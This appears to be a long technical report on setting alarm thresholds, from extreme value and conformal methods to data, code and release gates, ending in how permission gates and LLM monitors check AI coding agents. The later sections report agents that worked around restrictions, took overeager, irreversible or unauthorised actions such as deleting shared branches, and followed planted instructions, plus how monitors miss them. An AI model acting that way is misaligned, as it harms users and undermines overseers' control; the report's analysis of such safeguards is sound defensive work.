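Suppose 20 of 1,000 response times exceed 200 milliseconds, the scale is 10 milliseconds, and the team wants a risk of one in 10,000. The threshold is 253 milliseconds if the tail is exponential (γ close to 0) and 294 milliseconds if γ is 0.2. Only 20 readings determine the shape, so the threshold can be quite inaccurate at first.

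After that, SPOT flags any reading above the threshold and leaves it out of later calculations. It adds readings between *t* and the threshold to the fit and updates the curve. Siffer and colleagues tested it on network traffic recorded on two days in August 2012, looking for attackers who scan many machines for weak points. With *q* at one in 10,000, SPOT found 86% of the malicious connections and flagged just under 4% of the harmless ones. The setting *q* applies to time windows of 50 milliseconds, while the test counted every connection inside a flagged window. The 4% therefore does not contradict the setting, but *q* was not the false-alarm rate an analyst would have experienced.

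The method is still in use. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) applies it to spacecraft readings. It requires at least 30 readings in the tail and lets the threshold move by no more than 5% from one window to the next. The safe limit of extrapolation is less clear. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that a fitted tail can in principle reach false-alarm rates too low to estimate by counting, but it tests only rates of 1% and 0.1%.

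SPOT assumes that readings are independent and that their distribution stays the same. A variant, DSPOT, subtracts a moving average to adjust for drift, but it keeps every past peak in its fit. In a satellite's magnetic-field data, the peaks pointed upwards for the first 8,000 minutes and downwards afterwards, yet the early peaks kept the upper threshold high. Keeping only the most recent peaks would fix this.

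### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods make no guess about the shape of the tail. The team sets aside *n* normal readings and has any detector, however crude, score them. The p-value of a new reading is then

*p* = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

If the team flags readings with a p-value of 1% or less, on average at most 1% of normal readings will raise a false alarm. A bad detector will miss more anomalies, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

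The guarantee requires the set-aside scores and the scores of new normal readings to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) states this condition for its p-values. Live readings often violate it. If the shop sets aside readings from a quiet week and then starts a sale, the new scores are normal for a sale but come from a different distribution than the set-aside scores.

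Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate across all the sets of readings the team might have set aside. With 99 readings and a limit of 1%, the detector flags anything that scores higher than all 99. About one such set in seven happens to contain no very high score, which makes the true false-alarm rate higher than 2%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) presents a stricter version whose guarantee applies to the particular set the team used.

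With *n* set-aside readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a team that wants a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 of them. Siffer and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to prefer extreme value theory, which needs less data but relies on a modelling assumption.

### Many series at once

With 1,000 metrics, a fixed limit on each p-value keeps producing false alarms regardless of how many real faults there are. A team may care more about the share of its flags that are false. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate, and it is close to one minus precision. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends it as a natural measure of error when the number of tests is large.

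The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. For a false discovery rate of 10% across 1,000 metrics, the limit is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.0002 for the second, and so on. The procedure finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then flags that metric and all those ranked before it. The limit is therefore strict when one metric looks odd and looser when many do. With conformal p-values, the procedure needs a lot of data. If the team has set aside only 999 readings, no p-value can be below 0.001, which is the limit for the tenth metric in the ranking. The procedure then can't flag fewer than ten metrics at once, so it would miss a metric that fails alone.

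Conformal p-values also depend on one another, because they are all calculated from the same set-aside readings. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence does not break the control, though the guarantee again holds only on average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false flags in a batch, not just its expected value. These results assume that the readings are independent, but the shop's metrics are not, because the checkout service slows down whenever the payment service does.

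Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% in each minute does not guarantee that 90% of a day's flags are real. In a minute with no real fault, every flag is false, and the 10% setting allows a 10% chance of at least one. A healthy day of 1,440 minutes could therefore have about 144 minutes with flags, all of them false.

### When the baseline misleads

Any method that learns from past readings can fail when conditions change, and each remedy tends to cause a new error. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour by day and 100 by night. If the detector learns from the last few hours, it flags the rise every morning. If it learns from whole days, its limits widen to cover both levels, and it accepts a midday fall to 100 orders an hour, a 90% loss of trade. Comparing each hour with the same hour a week earlier solves both problems but fails on public holidays, when orders may not follow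 the usual weekly pattern.

Past faults in the baseline can cause false alarms or missed errors. If the shop was down last Monday at noon, this Monday's ordinary trade looks like a jump, and the detector raises a false alarm. In a control chart, past faults are more likely to cause a miss. Suppose 99 response times average 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and an outage adds one of 1,100 milliseconds. The average rises only to 110, but the standard deviation rises to 100, so the upper limit moves from 130 to 410 milliseconds.

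SPOT avoids this by leaving flagged readings out of its calculations. But if a new release permanently doubles memory use, every later reading exceeds the threshold, none of them enters the baseline, and the false alarm continues until someone resets the detector. Including these readings in the baseline would end the alarm, but a memory leak could then gradually become part of the baseline too.

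The choice therefore depends on knowing whether a change was intended, which a detector cannot determine from the readings alone. NIST advises recalculating limits only for a good reason, such as a major change in the process, because frequent recalculation would make it pointless to compare the present with the past. A detector connected to the shop's release records could apply that advice automatically, as long as it did not treat every release as harmless.

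### Do newer detectors beat simple ones?

Neural networks can learn daily cycles and relations between metrics. Some predict the next reading and flag large errors, while others compress a stretch of readings, rebuild it and flag whatever they rebuild badly. Much of the evidence published over the years that these detectors were improving rapidly is unreliable because of how researchers scored them.

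The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. From 2018, many papers calculated it after "point adjustment", which counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any of them. The reason, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), is that one alert during a fault may be enough for a timely response. The paper also shows point adjustment raising the F1 of one set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

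Random guessing can score well under this adjustment. Suppose 10,000 readings include five anomalies of 100 readings each, and a detector flags 2% of all readings at random. It has an 87% chance of hitting a given anomaly at least once. Each anomaly it hits counts as 100 correctly flagged readings, while each false alarm still counts as one error. Its F1 is about 0.77 with the adjustment and 0.03 without it. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues on real benchmarks, in which random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most datasets and the lowest unadjusted F1. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes some fixes, such as giving credit only if the first flag comes within a set number of readings from the start of the anomaly.

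*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether the replacement scores resist random guessing. The main test used 250 series with one anomaly each, and a score failed on a series if guessing reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With one random attempt, no replacement score failed on more than 11% of series. Some failed far more often when the tester made several attempts and reported only the best. Affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly, failed on a quarter of series after three attempts and on 98% after 41. Scores based on the ROC curve failed on a quarter after nine to eleven attempts. Scores based on precision and recall mostly held up, because anomalies made up only about 0.3% of a typical series and random flags were therefore rarely correct. Lyu recommends these scores and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made.

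Simple methods do well in careful comparisons. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) used ordinary linear regression to predict each reading as a weighted sum of recent ones, with the squared error as the anomaly score. Against 21 other detectors on six collections of single-metric series, regression had the best average rank on all three performance measures. One measure was the point-adjusted F1, and part of the table for the strictest measure looks like a copying error, because 16 of the 22 detectors have identical results on two unrelated collections. The other results also favor regression, though. On server data with many metrics, it scored 0.32 on the strictest measure, compared with 0.08 for the best neural network.

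The advantage depends on the type of anomaly. Regression was best at detecting sudden spikes and values that are unusual for their context. KAN-AD, a small neural detector, did better on abnormal trends. It also did better when the shape of a whole stretch was wrong, scoring 0.77 on the strictest measure against 0.48 for regression. Yugay and colleagues explain this by showing that regression on recent readings is equivalent to a broad class of statistical models with a short memory, which can't combine weak evidence spread over a long stretch.

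The newest candidates are time-series foundation models, which developers train on large collections of series from many fields and then apply to new data without further training. Their results vary widely. In figures from *Anlu* (2026), DADA has the highest F1 score of four such models on one collection of web-service data, at 48 out of 100, but the lowest on another collection, at 7, where TimeRCD reaches 41. *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports that its own model ranks an abnormal reading above a normal one 92% of the time on one spacecraft series, where seven of nine published detectors score between 31% and 54%, about as well as guessing or worse. On a second series, an existing detector beats it by 79% to 72%. Results on single series are weak evidence, particularly for a ROC-based score like this one. Some researchers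 now also compare their models with much simpler methods, as *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) does by testing its improved foundation models against one-line rules, such as predicting that the next reading will equal the last.

Better predictions do not solve the baseline problem. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that adds conformal bounds to a foundation model's forecasts, so that an engineer can read its score as a false-alarm rate. But the main challenge, according to the survey, is telling true anomalies from shifts in the data, errors in the model and harmless rapid variation.

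Benchmark precision also overstates what a team will see in use, because abnormal readings are more common in benchmarks. TSB-AD, a cleaned-up collection that excludes point adjustment, has 350 single-metric and 180 multi-metric test series, and *PaAno+* (2026) reports that 4.5% of readings in the first group and 5.0% in the second are abnormal. At a base rate of 5%, the shop's monitoring would have a precision of 68% instead of 29%.

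### Detectors that read AI agents' activity

An AI agent's mistakes may not appear in any metric until they have caused damage. A detector can look for them earlier by reading the record of the agent's activity, which is mostly text. This detector is usually another language model, which judges whether the behaviour was acceptable instead of measuring how far it was from an average.

In March 2026, OpenAI described such a system for the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran. OpenAI said this covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor assigns a severity level, and the system sends the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. It therefore flags problems but does not block anything, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a shorter delay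 could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's work on a task. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. The company also said it had found agents that too readily worked around restrictions in order to finish a task.

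These counts limit how high the false-alarm rate could be at the moderate level. If the total was at least 20 million, the system raised at most about one alert per 20,000 trajectories, with six or seven alerts a day. Even if every alert was wrong, the false-alarm rate would be at most about 0.005%. But OpenAI's figures don't include how many alerts were correct, so the precision could be high or low. They also don't separate the red-team alerts from the rest.

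They are even less informative about misses. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. This is hard to interpret without the number of reports. If there were ten, catching all ten would be compatible with a true recall as low as 74%. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, so the monitor may do worse on behaviour that nobody saw. The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that serious misbehaviour did not occur or that the monitor missed it. A monitor may be especially likely to miss an error if it is the same model as the agent or a closely related one. OpenAI has said that it also runs other monitors, including older models, over the same records. The red-team exercises could supply part of the missing evidence, since OpenAI can count how many incidents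 its staff provoked and how many of those the monitor flagged.

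## How do automated gates check data, code and releases?

Besides an agent's actions, the shop's gates could check data, code and releases. A data gate can compare the night's sales data, which retrain a model that recommends products, with earlier batches. A code gate can run the program with an AI agent's change, and a release gate can try the version containing that change on real customers.

### Data gates

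A data gate usually starts with a schema, which describes what each column may contain. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Deequ, Amazon's validation tool. Each review must have a unique identifier and one of five listed country codes as its marketplace, and the year can't be negative.

A schema misses values that are legal but wrong. At Google, a program that recorded the age of web documents switched from days to hours, so a 30-day-old document was given an age of 720. The number was valid and nothing crashed, but the error reached the search ranking. To catch such changes, the gate also compares each batch with past ones. For every column, it calculates statistics such as the mean, the number of rows and the share of values present, and fails the batch if any of them is outside its usual range.

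Tu and colleagues set that range automatically. The limits are μ ± β, where μ is the statistic's average over past batches. If its standard deviation is σ, the false-alarm rate is at most (σ/β)² by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. Suppose a column is on average 90% complete, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% give a false-alarm rate of at most 4%, and limits of 80% and 100% give at most 1%. For a statistic that grows steadily, such as the row count of an expanding website, the method applies the limits to the change from one batch to the next.

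Even a 1% false-alarm rate per test is far too high for a large table. If the shop's table has 200 columns and the gate runs five tests on each, a rate of 0.1% produces one false alarm per batch on average. If the tests are independent and the gate requires all of them to pass, it blocks 63% of good batches.

Tu and colleagues therefore cap the total false-alarm rate for each column, at 0.1% for example. They add up the false-alarm rates of the column's tests, which gives an upper limit on the total whether or not the tests are independent. Within that cap, they choose the tests that catch the most errors for their false-alarm rate, measured by deliberately damaging the column in 60 ways. But the cap applies to each column separately, so with 200 columns at 0.1% each, the gate could still block up to 20% of good batches. To keep the total at 1%, the shop would have to lower each column's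 cap to 0.005%.

Rules that a tool infers by itself can raise many false alarms or miss many errors. Song and He (2021), in *Auto-Validate*, found that Google's tool, TFDV, raised false alarms on over 90% of text columns in production data, and Deequ on over 20%. From a column of dates in March 2019, for example, TFDV inferred a fixed list of allowed values, so it would flag every date in April. When Tu and colleagues tested both tools on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's pipelines, most of the alarms were correct, but the tools missed many errors. Tu and colleagues blame fixed default settings, which can be too strict for one column and too loose for another. Their own method did better, although they had to create the test errors themselves because few real incidents had been documented.

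At Meta, a data gate decides whether a newly retrained model may go into service. Blocking too often keeps an old model in use, while blocking too rarely lets a broken one through. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* that testing the new model is not enough, because the test data probably have the same fault as the training data. Meta's engineers first set alerts for any input whose completeness dropped by more than 30%. The alerts produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them and, after months of adjusting thresholds, abandoned the method.

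Many of the false alarms came from related inputs. The models use tens of thousands of inputs, and several may record nearly the same thing, such as whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds or five. The replacement, called GATE, groups correlated inputs, averages their deviations and compares the result with earlier batches. It also defines corruption more narrowly, counting a batch as corrupted only if the model's performance drops afterwards. On two Instagram datasets, at thresholds that caught 90% of failures, its precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Each dataset covered about a month, and the first contained about five to ten failures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

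Language models can now also write data rules, which makes it easier to add tests, including ones that wrongly block valid data. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) have a model propose rules from faulty records and then filter out those that are incorrect, duplicate others, don't run or don't generalise. In *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), a model labels each proposed rule. One label marks rules that valid data are likely to break in future, and another marks rules that are far too narrow, such as one requiring latitude to lie between 40.71271 and 40.71279.

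### Code gates

A code change usually goes through several checks. The compiler rejects malformed code, automated tests run the program on chosen inputs, and static analysis searches the code for known patterns of error without running it. A person or a language model then reviews the change.

Google learned that engineers often don't fix the bugs that static analysis finds. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a dashboard of warnings that few engineers visited. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

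Google now judges a check by its "effective false positives", which are findings that lead to no positive action by the developer. These include correct findings that the developer doesn't understand and ignores, but not mistaken ones that prompt the developer to make the code clearer. One check correctly reported wrong arguments to a text-formatting function, but about once a week a developer complained that it was mistaken. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to explain which arguments the function accepts.

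In Google's review tool, developers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each finding. If an analyser's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, the team disables it until its author improves it. In January 2018 there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks, a ratio of about 5%. Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, though it matched the cutoff at other companies. A weakness of this measure is that developers may leave a serious fault alone because it is hard to fix, which counts against the analyser that found it.

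OpenAI faced a similar problem with the automated reviewer it trained for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want a comment's expected saving to exceed the cost of checking it plus the expected damage of a false alarm:

*P* × *S* > *V* + (1 − *P*) × *F*.

Here *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage if it is wrong. The developer pays *V* whether or not the comment is correct. Rearranged, the rule is to comment when *P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*), which becomes the earlier cost-based threshold if checking is free. The table uses invented costs of $15 for *V* and $25 for *F*.

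| Finding | Saving if correct | Comment if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bug that deletes customer data | $5,000 | 0.8% |
| Ordinary bug | $200 | 18% |
| Confusing variable name | $20 | 89% |
| Typo in a code comment | $10 | Never |

Even a correct comment about the typo loses $5, because checking it costs more than it saves. But the rule does not always favour precision. Under it, the reviewer should comment on a possible data-deleting bug even if such comments are wrong 99 times out of 100. OpenAI prioritised precision and accepted modestly lower recall because developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. In the formula, lost trust increases *F*. If a false alarm costs $150 because developers read later comments less carefully, the reviewer should raise an ordinary bug only when it is at least 47% likely to be real.

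Developers can adjust this setting with written instructions, from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many as possible. Making the reviewer better at telling real problems from false alarms required other changes. When OpenAI let it read the whole codebase and run code, instead of seeing only the changed lines, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further.

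When OpenAI is training a model to write code, it wants the checker to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate more false alarms, since no developer has to read them. The training checker can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used for both training and review could fail at both. A model trained to satisfy it might, for example, write overly cautious code.

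At OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments lead the author to change the code, so about 47% are effective false positives by the strict definition. The reviewer comments on 36% of the proposed changes that Codex cloud wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code. Google's 10% limit counts clicks and ignores findings that nobody clicks on, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that the reviewer would exceed that limit.

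The share of comments that lead to a change doesn't measure precision, because authors may ignore correct comments or act on wrong ones, particularly when Codex makes the edit for them. The lower share on Codex's code could mean that the comments are less accurate or that the authors are less attentive. The share also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, which matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. OpenAI did test recall, but only on bugs that people had already confirmed. Recall was higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less computation.

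OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) tries to measure the precision and recall of the company's own review bot. It defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopt, and recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. It gives the bot perfect precision on any change where the bot made no suggestions, so a bot that makes fewer suggestions can score better. A bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed doesn't lower the bot's recall.

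### Release gates

Tests rarely cover everything that real customers do. A release gate therefore sends a small share of traffic, called the canary, to the new version and leaves the rest, the control, on the old one. The gate then compares the two on measures such as error rate and response time, as Google's *Canarying Releases* describes. If they are similar, the new version receives more traffic. If the canary is clearly worse, the gate pauses the release, reverses it or alerts a person.

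Suppose a canary release sends 5% of traffic to a new version that fails 20% of its requests. The overall error rate is then only 1%. The small share of traffic protects customers but also makes the fault harder to spot in ordinary monitoring. For a service with a 99.9% target, 1% is a burn rate of 10, which is too low to trigger Google's fast paging rule, and the six-hour rule would take 3.6 hours to fire. Comparing the error rates of the old and new versions could reveal the fault within minutes.

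Because the new version (the canary) and the old version (the control) run at the same time, a sale or a change in the weather affects them equally. This avoids much of the baseline problem that live detectors have. Google considers it riskier to replace the old version completely and compare the service before and after. A side-by-side comparison can still fail if the versions share a database, because a bad canary may slow the control too and hide the difference.

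Google recommends perhaps no more than a dozen metrics for a canary. If each of 12 independent metrics wrongly fails 1% of good releases, the gate blocks 11% of them. Google also prefers errors and response times to processor use, which can make a canary so noisy that operators ignore or disable it. But if the shop's faulty release takes hours to fill the memory, it would pass a ten-minute canary that checks only errors and response times. The shop would need a longer canary, which would slow releases, or a memory metric, which would block more good ones. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

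### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. CrowdStrike updates its security program, the sensor, by releasing new code or by sending out content files that tell the existing code what behaviour to look for. The faulty update was a content file that had passed an automated validator.

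CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor release in February. A definition in that release listed 21 inputs for a new type of detection rule, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The test files and the first live files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. The July file required a specific value. The validator checked the file against the definition's 21 inputs and passed it. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data in memory and crashed Windows.

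The validator had checked the file against an incorrect description of the sensor. Running the file in a real sensor would have exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike had run such a test in March, but with a different file. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released the July file based on that test, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier files. None of the four earlier files had used one of the July file's inputs, so their success was not evidence that this input would work.

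CrowdStrike already released sensor code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it released content files without these stages because they were designed for a rapid response to new threats. The company withdrew the faulty content file after 78 minutes. A staged release would have limited the damage, though it would not have corrected the validator. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million, and a first stage inside the company might have spared customers. The gate would have had to treat missing reports as a sign of failure, because a computer that keeps restarting may not send an error report.

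CrowdStrike has since added release stages, with a waiting period after each, and now tests every new content file. But customers in the last stage wait longer for protection against a new attack.

### Blocking or warning

The main argument for blocking is that people can't overlook it. Google's developers ignored compiler warnings, so the compiler team turned the checks into errors that stop the build. False alarms are more disruptive when they stop the build, so Google reserves these errors for checks that have no effective false positives and concern correctness rather than style. Less certain checks appear as review comments, and the developer decides whether to act on them. Some teams also block code from entering the shared codebase, usually with highly specific checks that raise no false alarms.

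That standard is much stricter than the cost rule, which earlier supported a permission gate even though 98% of its blocks were false. Most of the difference comes from the consequences of each error. A false compiler error leaves a developer stuck on correct code, while Google can fix a bug in a live service fairly easily with a new release. Blocking makes more sense where a missed error can't be undone or where a safe fallback exists. Meta's data gate leaves the previous model in service, so one false block does little harm, though a long run of them leaves the model out of date. A false block by a canary also does little harm, unless it delays an urgent security fix.

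A team can start with warnings and block later. Before Google turns a check into a compiler error, it runs the check over its whole codebase and fixes every existing violation. The shop could run a new data gate for a month without blocking anything and count the good batches it would have blocked. But a month is too short to show that the gate rarely blocks good batches. Even if all 30 good batches pass, the gate could still block nearly 10% of good batches in the long run.

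### When the gate itself fails

If a gate crashes, times out or lacks the data for a decision, it either "fails open", which lets work proceed unchecked, or "fails closed", which stops it. Suppose ten releases are waiting while the shop's release gate is down. If 5% of releases are bad, the gate normally catches 80% of the bad ones, and each bad release that ships costs $10,000, failing open adds an expected $4,000 in costs. Failing closed is cheaper if the delay costs less than $400 per release.

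This calculation assumes that the gate's failure is unrelated to the item it was checking. A file that crashes the validator is far more likely than usual to be bad, and failing open would let it through. Failing closed can block the release that would fix whatever disabled the gate, so a team that chooses it needs another way to release an urgent fix.

In its first week, GATE raised alerts almost at random because it had too few past batches for comparison. Shankar and colleagues suggest that simpler rules, such as flagging a 30% drop in completeness, may be more useful until GATE has enough batches.

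## How do permission gates for AI agents work, and how often are they wrong?

A permission gate has to judge whether the person who set the task would want a particular action, often from only a sentence or two of instructions. In contrast, a data gate can compare a batch with earlier batches, and a release gate can compare a new version with the old one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published designs and error rates for the permission gates on their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Outside researchers have measured much higher error rates, largely because they used requests that didn't specify what the agent was allowed to touch.

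### One command through auto mode

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic cites this as an example of what its permission gate, auto mode, should block.

Auto mode first applies allow rules. The agent can read files and search code without a check, because neither changes anything, and it can run commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends advance approvals that cover almost any program, such as one for every Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands run unchecked. It also exempts edits to files inside the project, because checking them would slow routine coding and the team can review them later in the version history.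 The deletion fits none of these exemptions, so it goes to a classifier, which in March 2026 was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier has two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, the command runs. Otherwise the same model rereads the material and reasons before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. Here the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier should refuse.

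The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. An explanation could lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and output from a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic included both explanations and output, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. Showing the classifier only the commands gave the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

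### What the second stage adds

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | False blocks, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

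Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage stops 850 and the second releases 810 of them, leaving 40 false blocks. The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions that reach it, but only about 11% of the overeager ones. The second stage's slow reasoning is needed for fewer than one action in ten, and it takes less computation than a fresh check because the system has already processed nearly all of the prompt.

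The second stage can't reduce misses, since it doesn't check the actions that the first stage allowed. It reduces false blocks because the gate blocks an action only if it fails both stages. Requiring every checker to approve an action reduces misses but increases false blocks. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 access requests for which a conventional access-control program supplied the right answers. One model wrongly approved a single request. Adding a second model with a veto removed that error but also blocked 171 legitimate requests.

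In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Refusal with a chance to continue

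When auto mode refuses a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. In the branch example, it could delete only the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove. A false block therefore usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. If every block ended the session, even a low false-block rate would keep many long tasks from finishing.

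After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands approval back to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends. At the published false-block rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 false blocks. A session that reaches 20 refusals much sooner probably has an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden, or a legitimate task that the agent can't finish because the gate blocks every route.

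The number of refusals alone doesn't show how well a gate works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one refusal, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and does not slow legitimate work. But a gate that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and never stopped a harmful one would produce the same 10% if a typical session had only 26 harmless actions.

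### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands but can't use the network. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person.

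In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and Auto-review checked the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Auto-review gives its reviewer more information than auto mode does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. After a refusal, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer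 still checks.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% were all false blocks only if the users were always right. That 0.9% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it excludes routine work inside the sandbox. Auto-review refused 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox. None of these figures measures misses.

OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review mostly allowed the missed cases because the actions were not serious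 enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. Some of those misses may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

### Tests with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that tests auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Its 128 prompts ask an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many items they could cover and whether they involve a production system. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another user's job has nearly the same name. Each prompt comes with a list of what the agent may change and what it must leave alone.

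The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted list. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 20%.

Many of the misses were changes that the classifier never checked. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode exempts, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. The exemption is based on the assumption that project files contain code that someone will review later, but in this test they also held the live lists of jobs and stored files. The simulated systems probably made such edits more common than usual, because the agent edited the files when it couldn't find the normal command. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked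 32% of the permitted ones.

Overall, auto mode still raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 30% without the gate to 33% with it. The largest gain was in restarting services, from 44% to 59%, although the gate often blocked permitted restarts in production and the agent retried them one by one.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. They labelled the actions with a program that compares each action's targets with the permitted list, instead of the language model that Ji and colleagues had used. They counted only actions that the agents submitted to the checker, so the comparable AmPermBench results are those for the 160 actions that the classifier saw.

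| Gate tested | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Ji and colleagues) | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) | 102% |
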